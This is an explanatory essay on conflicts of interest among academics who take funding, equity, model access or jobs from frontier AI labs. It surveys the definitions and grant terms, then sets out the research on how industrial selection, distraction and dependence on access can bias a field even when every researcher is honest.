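# Conflicts of interest among academics with funding, equity or positions from frontier AI labs

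## Conflicts of interest and the ties between academics and frontier labs

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of the university researchers who study those models receive grants, computing time, consulting fees or shares from the companies, or hold jobs at them alongside a professorship. Some of these researchers also test the models, referee papers about them and advise governments on them. This creates a conflict of interest, because other people then depend on the judgment of someone with a stake in the outcome.

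Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, went on leave in 2026 to work at Anthropic. In July, the US Federal Reserve made him one of three leaders of a task force on how technologies such as AI affect productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve (2026) has said that its outside advisers will "operate independently", and its page for the task force, *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), lists his Stanford chair and his leave at Anthropic together. Anthropic says that Jones serves as an independent expert, as Tiku reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026). The arrangement is public, and it is not evidence that his advice will favour Anthropic. Whether he has a conflict of interest is a separate question, which depends on how the term is defined.

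### What counts as a conflict of interest

Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001) gives a widely used definition of a conflict of interest. A person has one when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. The interest can be money, but it can also be a loyalty, a worry or an emotion, provided it tends to make the person's judgment "less reliable than it would normally be". *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which counts company affiliations among authors who work on natural language processing, quotes this definition.

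Jones meets both conditions. The Federal Reserve relies on him to assess the economic effects of AI, and his current employer sells AI. The condition about reliance is easy to overlook. A professor of Greek who owns shares in a lab has an interest in the company but no conflict. A conflict would arise if the university asked the professor to help choose which chatbot to buy. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every academic who also holds a company affiliation as having a conflict by definition, which they acknowledge is a strict reading. It is reasonable for academics who publish research, since readers rely on what they write.

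Having a conflict, being biased by it and failing to disclose it are separate, but discussions often confuse them. A conflict is a feature of someone's situation. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, it requires only a potential for biased behaviour, not any particular behaviour. An economist who takes a salary from a lab but would have reached the same conclusion without it has a conflict and no bias, while a researcher with no tie to any company can still be biased by enthusiasm for the technology or dislike of it.

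Failure to disclose a conflict of interest is weak evidence of bad faith. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found several papers in which researchers named their company funding but declared no competing interests. They attribute this to the norms of the field and to researchers' belief that their ties do not matter, rather than to concealment. Disclosure also does not remove a conflict, because a researcher who declares shares in a company still has a financial interest in it. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) call disclosure only a first step and warn that institutions may treat it as permission to do nothing more.

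An obvious objection is that every researcher has interests of some kind, so that singling out company money is arbitrary. A Scottish judge took roughly this view in 2005, in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had given their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy, who work on bias in medical research, think he had it the wrong way round, and they offer three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

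- The person could in principle get rid of it. An investigator can sell shares but cannot shed a scientific training.
- It pushes judgment in a predictable direction. Company sponsorship tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can seek it on either side of a dispute.
- Its effects can spread well beyond one person, because a sponsor can fund many researchers at once and amplify a single point of view.

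The tests are useful but do not fully answer the objection. An academic who has built a reputation on warnings about AI also leans in a predictable direction. Company money differs because it pushes a whole field in the same direction, while intellectual commitments vary from one researcher to the next. The evidence Bero and Grundy cite for this effect comes from drugs, tobacco, food and chemicals. Whether company money has the same effect on AI research is an empirical question.

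### The kinds of tie

Competing interests in language model research can take many forms. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) was published with a completed disclosure checklist for such research, whose item on competing interests covers research funding, free access to compute or models, current and former affiliations, shares, and family members who work for a company. Authors are asked to declare these whether or not they believe the research was affected. One author reported that a Swiss public grant had paid for about $70 of model access and that no AI company had contributed anything.

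The table lists the main ties between academics and labs. A tie here is any link through which a lab could benefit or harm an academic.

| Tie | What the academic stands to gain or lose | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for staff and equipment on an agreed project, and the chance of renewal | Authors can name it in a paper's funding statement; some companies publish lists of winners |
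| Unrestricted gift | Money with no specified work attached, which the company may or may not repeat | Often nothing, unless the recipient mentions it |
| Compute credits | Free or discounted use of models and machines, without which some experiments are unaffordable | An acknowledgement in the paper, if the authors think to write one |
| Consulting | Personal income on top of a university salary | Little, unless the consultant declares it |
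| Equity | Personal wealth that rises and falls with the company's value | Little, unless the holder declares it |
| Dual appointment | A company salary, colleagues and resources, with a professorship kept in reserve | The post itself is usually public; the pay and conditions usually are not |
| Board seat | Standing and a say in the company's decisions, sometimes with pay | The company normally announces it, but a reader of the academic's papers may never learn of it |
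| Privileged access to models or data | Studies that nobody else can do, for as long as the company allows them | The methods section may reveal the access, though not always its conditions |
| Hope of a future job | A career move that a hostile paper might spoil | Nothing |

Public records can miss most of the funding that academics receive from technology companies. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched these records for links between academics and four companies, including Google and Meta. For the academics who had edited the papers, they could also check CVs. Of the years in which a given company had funded an editor, only 14 percent appeared in published funding statements or the companies' lists of awards. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 25 percent, but even at 25 percent, most of the funding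 would be invisible to an ordinary reader. The figure covers only grants and awards that the editors were willing to list on their CVs. The researchers say their method could not detect unrestricted gifts, shares, board membership or consulting.

Their own declaration illustrates how common such ties are, even among people who study the problem. Two of the four had given a paid talk at Amazon. Google and Meta had paid for team members' accommodation at conferences, and Microsoft had given money and cloud computing credits to the research centre that two of them belong to.

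Academics' positions at AI companies are easier to see than the money they receive from them. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) describes several positions held by Harvard faculty. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is also on the technical staff of OpenAI, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Another physicist, Christopher Stubbs, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's board. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a role in which he had helped secure access to models including Anthropic's Claude. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. His seat on the trust raises the same difficulty as a seat on the company's board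 would, because he helps to oversee a company whose products his colleagues may ask him to assess.

Privileged access gives a company a different kind of influence over academics, because the company can refuse or withdraw that access. In the best-documented example, Meta worked with outside academics on studies of its social media platforms, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The observer charged with overseeing the process called this "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that the agreements researchers sign to use company data can give the company leverage over what they publish. A lab that lets an academic study an unreleased model is in a similar position, although the terms vary.

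The hope of a future job is the hardest tie to identify. The checklist covers current and former affiliations but not prospective ones, and nobody could verify that someone hopes for a job. Such a hope still fits the Davis and Stark definition. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old office floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic in mind. In May 2026 Casper announced that he would never work for a big technology company, so an academic can give up the prospect, as Bero and Grundy's first test requires. The result of their second test is less clear, because someone who wants a job will normally avoid offending the employer, but a lab may also want to hire a well-known critic.

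### Where the conflict matters

The same tie to a lab can be harmless in one role and serious in another, depending on who relies on the academic and how easily those people could find someone else. Three roles matter most for frontier AI.

Users, regulators and other researchers rely on academics' evaluations of a lab's models, often without being able to repeat the tests. The evaluator may depend on the lab for the model, computing time and permission to evaluate the next release. Stepping aside, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, works badly if only people with ties to the lab have access to the model.

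Referees and editors decide which papers appear and what their authors must change. They could usually step aside easily, since a journal can look for another referee, but readers seldom know who refereed a paper and so cannot tell whether anyone should have stepped aside. A referee's or editor's ties to a company also affect authors who have no such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies help the researchers they select to become prominent, and that prominent researchers become the gatekeepers of their field. A company's preferred topics and methods can spread in this way without any misconduct.

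Governments ask academics for independent advice that a company's own staff cannot give. Officials can hear from a lab whenever they like. If the professor on a panel also works for a lab, they may believe they have heard a second, independent view when it was only partly independent. Replacements are also scarce. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that there is no "endless bench" of experts who know the technology well and have the public's trust.

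### Why academics accept ties

Most academics who take a lab's money or access do so because universities cannot supply what their work requires. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that large companies hold the data, computing power and skilled staff that modern AI research depends on. By 2024, companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Frazier and Bharat Chandar, who chose to stay in universities, point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that lab employees work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. Academics who study the safety of the newest systems may therefore be limited to older models if they turn down every tie. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind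 for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The same article cites a working paper that puts the pay gap between the top 1 percent of AI researchers in companies and their counterparts in universities at about $1.5 million a year.

Academics also have less material reasons to work with labs. Bosten and Kleinberg cite earlier research in which academics worked with companies partly to have more effect on society, and labs can offer them a part in what the labs present as the world's most urgent problem. Casper, despite his pledge, told Tiku that he would accept lab money if it reached him through a third party, and mentioned the uncertain state of federal science funding. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharper critics of company influence, do not want a complete separation,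 because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and gets their findings into products.

If ties are this common and often this useful, a general rule against them would prevent a good deal of research. How far to restrict them depends on what academics must disclose about their links with labs and whether they do so, and on whether dependence on labs changes what they study and what they are willing to criticise. Much of the first question can be answered from journals' rules and the papers themselves. The second is harder to answer, because a company can make the literature friendlier without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers who already agree with it.

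## What labs give academics and on what terms

The terms of a lab's support for academics can matter as much as the amount, because a company that chooses every recipient or reads papers before publication has more influence than one that only pays a university. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced large programmes for outside researchers. They disclosed the amounts and the subjects they wanted studied, but said much less about who owns the results and whether the company may see a draft.

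### Gifts and research contracts

A company usually pays for university research through either a gift or a sponsored research contract. The university owes the company nothing in return for a gift, including reports, data or papers, and the company generally has no legal claim if the research fails or embarrasses it. Under a sponsored research contract, the university promises specified work for an agreed price. The contract normally settles who owns any inventions and data, and it often gives the company a month or two to read a manuscript before the researchers submit it. Companies typically use that time to look for confidential information and inventions they could patent.

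A gift leaves the researcher freer than a contract does, but it attracts less scrutiny. At American universities, a contract typically goes to an office of sponsored research, whose staff read the terms and may check whether the professor has a financial interest in the company. A gift typically goes to the fundraising office, which has no description of the work to check and little reason to ask about the professor's shares or consulting. The university is the legal recipient, so the professor may not have to report the money as personal income, even if the company chose the professor and the university passes the money to the professor's laboratory. Some universities do review gifts that support a named researcher.

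The word "unrestricted" refers only to what the recipient must do with the money. The company still decides whom to support.

In the 2024 round of its academic research awards, Google selected proposals from professors, generally paid their universities up to $100,000 as an unrestricted gift, and published the winners' names. Such a gift gives Google no right to own the results or review a paper. OpenAI's best-known safety grants date from December 2023, when the company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers.

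### OpenAI's data for economists

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange works more like a contract. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to propose studies using its data on how people use its tools. Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a six-month study would receive $70,000 if the assistant were funded throughout. The main attraction is probably the data, which researchers can see only under a non-disclosure agreement.

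OpenAI promises researchers independence in designing and analysing their studies but gives them less freedom over publication. They must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's own economists and coordinate any publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checks on privacy and legal compliance are reasonable when the data come from customers. The other two purposes leave more room for pressure, since a reviewer could ask a researcher to add "context" to a finding that ChatGPT had put people out of work. OpenAI does not state whether it can block a paper or only comment on it. It calls the published terms preliminary and leaves binding obligations to a written agreement with each recipient.

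OpenAI's choice of projects may affect the research more than the review does. Its priority questions include some uncomfortable ones, such as which workers AI displaces and whether it concentrates market power, but the company also favours proposals that make good use of its data. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that usage data will not show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, whereas watching a company redesign its workflow would. A programme built around usage data may therefore draw economists away from the studies most likely to detect job losses, even if OpenAI never changes their papers.

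### Anthropic's $200 million fund

Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund is much larger. The company announced an initial $200 million in June 2026, with few details of how it would spend the money, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. More followed in July, in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund has five priorities:

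- how employers introduce AI into workplaces
- retraining and other help for people changing jobs
- income support for workers whom AI displaces
- ways to give workers a share in the profits from AI
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

Anthropic wants to pay for large field trials and pilot schemes, mostly at $5 million to $30 million each. $200 million would cover about 7 to 40 projects of that size. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply. Individual professors can lead projects but cannot apply on their own.

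In 2025 Anthropic ran a far smaller version of the programme, offering economists $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for its Claude models, for studies they could finish within six months. The work did not necessarily have to be peer-reviewed, a company representative said, according to BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom, Anthropic launches program to track AI’s economic fallout*. Even a $5 million grant from the new fund would be a hundred times the largest of those awards. Anthropic says it moved to larger grants partly because many small ones were hard to manage.

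In the agenda, Anthropic does not state who will choose the recipients, who will own the results or whether it may review papers before publication. It wants partners who will share findings publicly at "key milestones", because earlier evidence may be more useful. If the grant agreements require this, the company would find it harder to suppress unwelcome results, but policymakers would also see some findings before peer review. In late November 2026 the fund's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed the research priorities but no recipients.

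The conflict of interest is weaker in some of these projects than in others. A trial of unemployment insurance has no obvious result that would help Anthropic sell Claude. An experiment on AI in the workplace is closer to a test of the product, because the company could use a finding that AI raised output without harming workers. Anthropic also has a stake in the policy research, because the fund will support tests of measures that the company proposed in June.

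All five of Anthropic's priorities concern how society should adapt to AI. None covers whether companies should introduce it more slowly, although Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its list. Some of the research could still lead to policies that would cost the company money. For example, Anthropic is offering to fund comparisons of taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation.

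### The dispute over taking the money

The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, is a prominent critic of this kind of funding. In September 2026, in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting Anthropic's offer. Before the fund existed, O'Connor (2025) had argued in social media posts that technology companies decide which academics and projects to support, and disproportionately choose those whose methods and aims tend to produce positive findings about their products, a process known as industrial selection. One of her examples is a focus on social media users, rather than platforms' algorithms and business models, as the main cause of misinformation and polarisation.

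The objection applies to Anthropic's fund even if the company never interferes with a paper. A research group with a $20 million grant can hire staff, train students and run trials that its rivals cannot afford. Because so few projects share the money, Anthropic's choices could influence for years which economists and policies dominate the debate about AI and work. The agenda does not say who chooses the recipients. This is its most important omission, because an independent selection panel would remove much of Anthropic's influence.

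Anthropic justifies the fund by saying that nobody yet knows which policies would work in an economy transformed by AI, and that AI could change society faster than ordinary research funding can respond. Tiku reported that Jack Clark, who heads the company's internal think tank, has said Anthropic's research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Trials of income support or guaranteed jobs are also expensive, and an academic who turns down Anthropic's money may be unable to run one.

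Both arguments can be right, because the trials may be well worth running even if Anthropic should not decide who runs them. If outsiders chose the projects and the researchers controlled publication, the fund could keep most of the benefits Anthropic describes while giving the company much less influence.

Anthropic may soon have far more to give. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), it committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic will own the fund outright and may use it for large donations to nonprofits. It has not promised any of this money to universities. If they receive some, they will depend on a donor whose ability to give rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

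### Free access to models

Anthropic has published fuller terms for its AI for Science Program, which gives scientists credits to use Claude for free. Under the terms, last updated in August 2026, the company chooses recipients at its sole discretion, after checking that their projects do not raise biosecurity concerns, and decides how much each receives. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and they allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely.

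The rules give Anthropic no claim on the results and no right to review a paper. They are also the entire agreement on the subject, so Anthropic appears to have no contractual power over what recipients publish about their work. Its ordinary terms of service still govern what recipients enter into Claude and the output they receive.

Applicants must promise that they have any consent their university requires. A researcher who thinks of the credits as a discount rather than research funding may never ask for that consent. Readers may not find out about the credits, because Anthropic is allowed to publicise recipients' names but doesn't have to. Undisclosed credits matter most when an academic uses them to evaluate Anthropic's own models.

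### University-wide agreements

Some ties cover a whole university. OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Duke, in *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). That averages about $3.3 million each, but OpenAI did not publish the individual shares. It also did not say who would own the results or whether it could review papers before publication.

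The University of Michigan receives credits for OpenAI's models, research grants for its faculty and money for computing power, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. It can buy the computing power from any provider, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI. The agreement also includes joint research projects. Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who leads the partnership, welcomed the chance to work with OpenAI's researchers and use its leading models. The university does not say who will choose the grant recipients.

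Michigan also made an early $20 million investment in OpenAI, which became equity and could return about $2 billion, according to court filings described in Ground News' *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI bet aims for $2B return*. The officials who would review a professor's ties to OpenAI therefore work for an institution that stands to gain if the company does well, though the investment is not evidence that Michigan favours OpenAI in its research.

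The table compares the published terms of the four current programmes.

| Programme | What it gives | Who chooses | Who owns the results | Company review before publication | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million in total, mostly $5–30 million a project | Not stated in the agenda | Not stated in the agenda | Not stated in the agenda | None on the fund's page in late November 2026 |
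| Anthropic AI for Science Program | Claude credits; Anthropic sets the amount | Anthropic | No claim by Anthropic in the rules | No right of review in the rules | Anthropic may name them but need not |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month, and usage data | OpenAI, by published criteria | Not stated in the call | Yes; whether OpenAI can block a paper is unclear | Not stated in the call |
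| OpenAI NextGenAI | $50 million across 15 institutions | Not stated for individual projects | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Institutions only |

### Professors on leave

A job creates a closer tie than any of these programmes, and many of the academics who joined labs in 2026 kept their university posts. In a rough count, The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. The count includes people who have left their universities for good, so it does not show how many hold two posts.

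The table below lists several of the best-known cases. Most details come from Tiku. Those for Jain, Koyejo and Li come from The Information, as relayed by 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

| Academic | University | Company | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Jones, economist | Stanford | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek, economist | Virginia | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alexander Imas, economist | Chicago | Google | On leave |
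| Jacob Tsimerman, mathematician | Toronto | OpenAI | On leave |
| Aaron Chatterji, economist | Duke | OpenAI | On leave |
| Rahul Jain, AI researcher | Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo, computer scientist | Stanford | Meta | Unclear whether on full leave or still teaching |
| Bo Li, AI researcher | Illinois | Meta | Not stated |

Chatterji was already OpenAI's chief economist before 2026. Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

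Leave lets a professor return to the university and gives the company an expert who, as Tiku points out, retains some of the authority of an outsider. The practice is well established. Chikis, Dinlersoz and Goldschlag mention in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's work on AI. Some labs also allowed established academics to work part-time for a university and keep teaching. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

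Many of those on leave may never return. 张 reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who took leave to join labs to stay there, because they would find it hard to go back to a university's limited computing power. About 70 percent of AI researchers who moved from universities to companies were still in companies five years later, according to 爱范儿's summary of the study by Chikis and colleagues. That figure is not specific to people on leave, who may be more likely to return. Still, a professor who expects to stay at a lab has more reason to protect the relationship than one visiting for a year.

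Academics who join a lab may also have less freedom to publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check the account. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he is not an obvious opponent of the industry.

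### Pay and equity

Little is public about what these professors earn. Tiku describes the offers only as better pay and possibly stock options in a company worth a trillion dollars.

The best pay figures cover AI researchers as a group. Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 of them, according to Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that the best-paid 1 percent in companies now earn about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1 percent in universities. Company pay at that level has risen from about twice university pay to about five times. These figures may be a poor guide to what a lab pays an economist or a mathematician.

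Individual offers can be much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security, 2026). That researcher had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is weak evidence of the usual terms for a professor on leave.

Equity could create a greater conflict of interest than salary. A salary stops when the job ends, but a professor who returns to a university may still own shares in the lab. Those shares could gain or lose value because of a regulation the professor recommends or a safety problem the professor reports.

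## How a tie can bias research without dishonesty

Researchers who take company money often resent the suggestion that it has corrupted them, and many may be right. A company can bias a field's results even if everyone in the field is honest. Sometimes the money shifts a researcher's judgment without the researcher noticing. In other cases nobody's judgment changes, and the bias comes from which people and questions the company chooses to support.

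### Motivated judgment

When evidence is ambiguous, people tend to favour the side they are working for. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second. The auditors had no money at stake and were probably on their guard against bias, since the consent form mentioned it and their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had shut down after a criminal conviction.

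In another experiment, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation, which they had reason to slant towards their client, and then a private one. The researchers offered an extra $3 for a private valuation close to an expert panel's. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the agents believed their own slanted figures. One possible reason is that people who have argued for one side remember its arguments more easily. An earlier article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), used the term "moral seduction" for the way a conflict of interest can compromise professionals without their realising it.

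Research on technology is open to this kind of bias because researchers must decide what to measure, for how long, and how strong a result must be before it counts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of whether Facebook improved well-being. Later studies of the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter standard. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of tests, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The corrected result would still have been significant under the well-being study's threshold. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the example is not evidence that anyone favoured Meta, but it does show that whether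 a result is reported as significant can depend on a choice that a researcher could defend either way.

None of these experiments shows how large the bias is among academics with ties to frontier labs. A professor with an unrestricted gift may never discuss results with the company, unlike an auditor, who works for a client who wants a particular answer.

### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats to illustrate how a company can bias a field through its choice of researchers. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard looked at whether patients survived, which could take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle looked at whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

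Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth's views stayed the same, but researchers like him could now publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

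Holman and Bruner argue that industrial selection needs only three conditions: researchers use different methods, productive researchers gain influence, and a company can choose whom to fund. They tested the idea in a computer simulation, which works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists choose between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Patients actually do better without the drug, recovering 50 percent of the time rather than 45 percent.
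2. In each round, every scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Scientists measure recovery differently, so the same drug looks better by some methods than by others. Each scientist's apparent recovery rates come from a normal distribution centred on the true rates. A larger variance means that methods differ more.
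4. The company funds any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the drug must appear to work more than 48 percent of the time. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.
5. In each round there is a 2 percent chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials.

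In the simulation, the scientists settled on the better option less often as the company spent more. The money had no effect when all the scientists used the same method. It never influenced their beliefs directly, because they responded only to evidence.

Public funding can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive scientists, it gave extra money to many whom the company had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded trials, which in practice would require researchers to reliably disclose their company funding.

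A simpler example with invented numbers shows how selection works. Ten research groups each publish ten papers a year on whether a product causes harm. Five use method A, which finds harm in 60 percent of papers, and five use method B, which finds it in 30 percent. A company then pays for the method B groups to double their output. Over time, some groups close and new ones open, and the new groups adopt each method in proportion to the papers published with it. The company also pays for new groups that use method B to double their output.

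| Stage | Method A papers | Method B papers | Papers reporting harm | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 50 | 50 | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Method B groups double their output | 50 | 100 | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| New groups replace the old ones | About 33 | About 133 | 60 of about 167 | 36% |

No researcher has changed their mind, and the number of papers reporting harm has risen from 45 to 60. The company could truthfully say that critical research has grown since it began funding the field. If it stopped funding the field, the share of papers reporting harm would recover only to 40 percent, because two-thirds of the groups would now use method B. The example doesn't specify which method is right, and if method A exaggerates the harm, the company's money has made the literature more accurate.

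*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) criticizes the original simulation for assuming that the company knows in advance what each scientist's method tends to find, which no real company could know. In the paper's own simulation, with 100 scientists, the company started without this knowledge and learned from the results of the work it funded. It could still often prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, especially when their methods varied widely. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. The paper therefore suggests that funders consider lotteries, perhaps among proposals that have passed a quality check.

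Both simulations show that industrial selection is possible, but not that frontier labs practise it. Labs often choose which academics to support, as Anthropic does with its credits for scientists. In social media research, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration that Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find. Industrial selection would produce such a pattern, but so would a policy of supporting the most accomplished researchers.

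### Industrial distraction

Accurate research can mislead people if it draws their attention away from a company's product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise as its main example. Exercise does affect health, and the research may be sound, but it may encourage people to blame obesity on inactivity rather than on sugary drinks.

Even a perfectly rational person can respond in this way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that sugary drinks are causing obesity and a 40 percent chance that inactivity is. When they learn that obesity has risen, they should become more confident in both causes. In O'Connor and Freeborn's model, the figures rise to about 77 and 52 percent. If the person then learns for certain that inactivity is a cause, they should become less confident that sugary drinks are also to blame, an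 effect statisticians call "explaining away". Their confidence should fall to about 63 percent, because inactivity already explains some of the rise in obesity.

O'Connor and Freeborn object that the company has chosen which truths people hear. People who hear a great deal about inactivity and little about sugar can draw reasonable conclusions from accurate studies and still end up with a distorted picture.

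A company can also distract people with a supposed remedy, such as cigarette filters, or with the side effects of a policy it dislikes. Claims about the remedy are usually false, because a company with a real remedy would not need propaganda. The side effects, however, can be real. American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed wind turbines for killing whales, and scientists do have some concerns about how the turbines affect whales.

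The focus on social media users that O'Connor criticises is a form of distraction too. Facebook produced a study that attributed polarisation more to users than to its algorithm, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on ways to discourage users from sharing undesirable content. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) imagines an AI company doing something similar by funding research on nuclear weapons or pandemics, or by funding philosophers who argue that a world without work can still be meaningful.

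Distraction and selection often overlap. Coca-Cola, for instance, promoted academics who already emphasised exercise. But distraction can work even if every researcher uses the same method, because it changes which questions they answer.

### Dependence on access

Academics who need a company's models or data have a reason not to offend it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) argues that critical research on technology companies is nearly impossible without access to systems that the companies treat as trade secrets.

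Companies have withdrawn support from universities in retaliation. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. If an AI lab withdrew a critic's access in the same way, other academics might become more cautious.

Withdrawing access can also bias the literature even if no researcher becomes more cautious. If a lab renews access for friendly researchers and not for critics, the friendly ones will write most of the studies of its newest models. Early computational social scientists similarly feared that a privileged group with private data would publish papers that nobody else could criticise or replicate.

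This mechanism should be strongest for unreleased models and private data on how people use a lab's products. Once a model is on sale, a critic can usually pay to test it. A lab that cut off a well-known critic would also risk bad publicity.

### Caution about a future employer

The best evidence that people treat possible employers leniently comes from a study of US patent examiners rather than academics. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

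The examiners were also lenient towards other prospective employers, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. This suggests that the examiners were protecting their job prospects. Without this evidence, their leniency towards the firms that later hired them could mean that those firms chose examiners who already thought well of them. The patents they granted were broader and received fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

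The effect may be weaker among academics. An examiner can give a firm a valuable legal right, while one favourable paper is seldom worth much to a lab. But an academic who publishes a hostile paper could lose a job that pays several times a professor's salary.

### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla brought many of these concerns into the debate about AI by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argued that tobacco companies funded universities to appear socially responsible, influence universities' decisions and what scientists studied, and find sympathetic academics who could be useful to them. They said technology companies' money could serve the same purposes. At four leading universities, they found that just over half of the computer science professors whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies.

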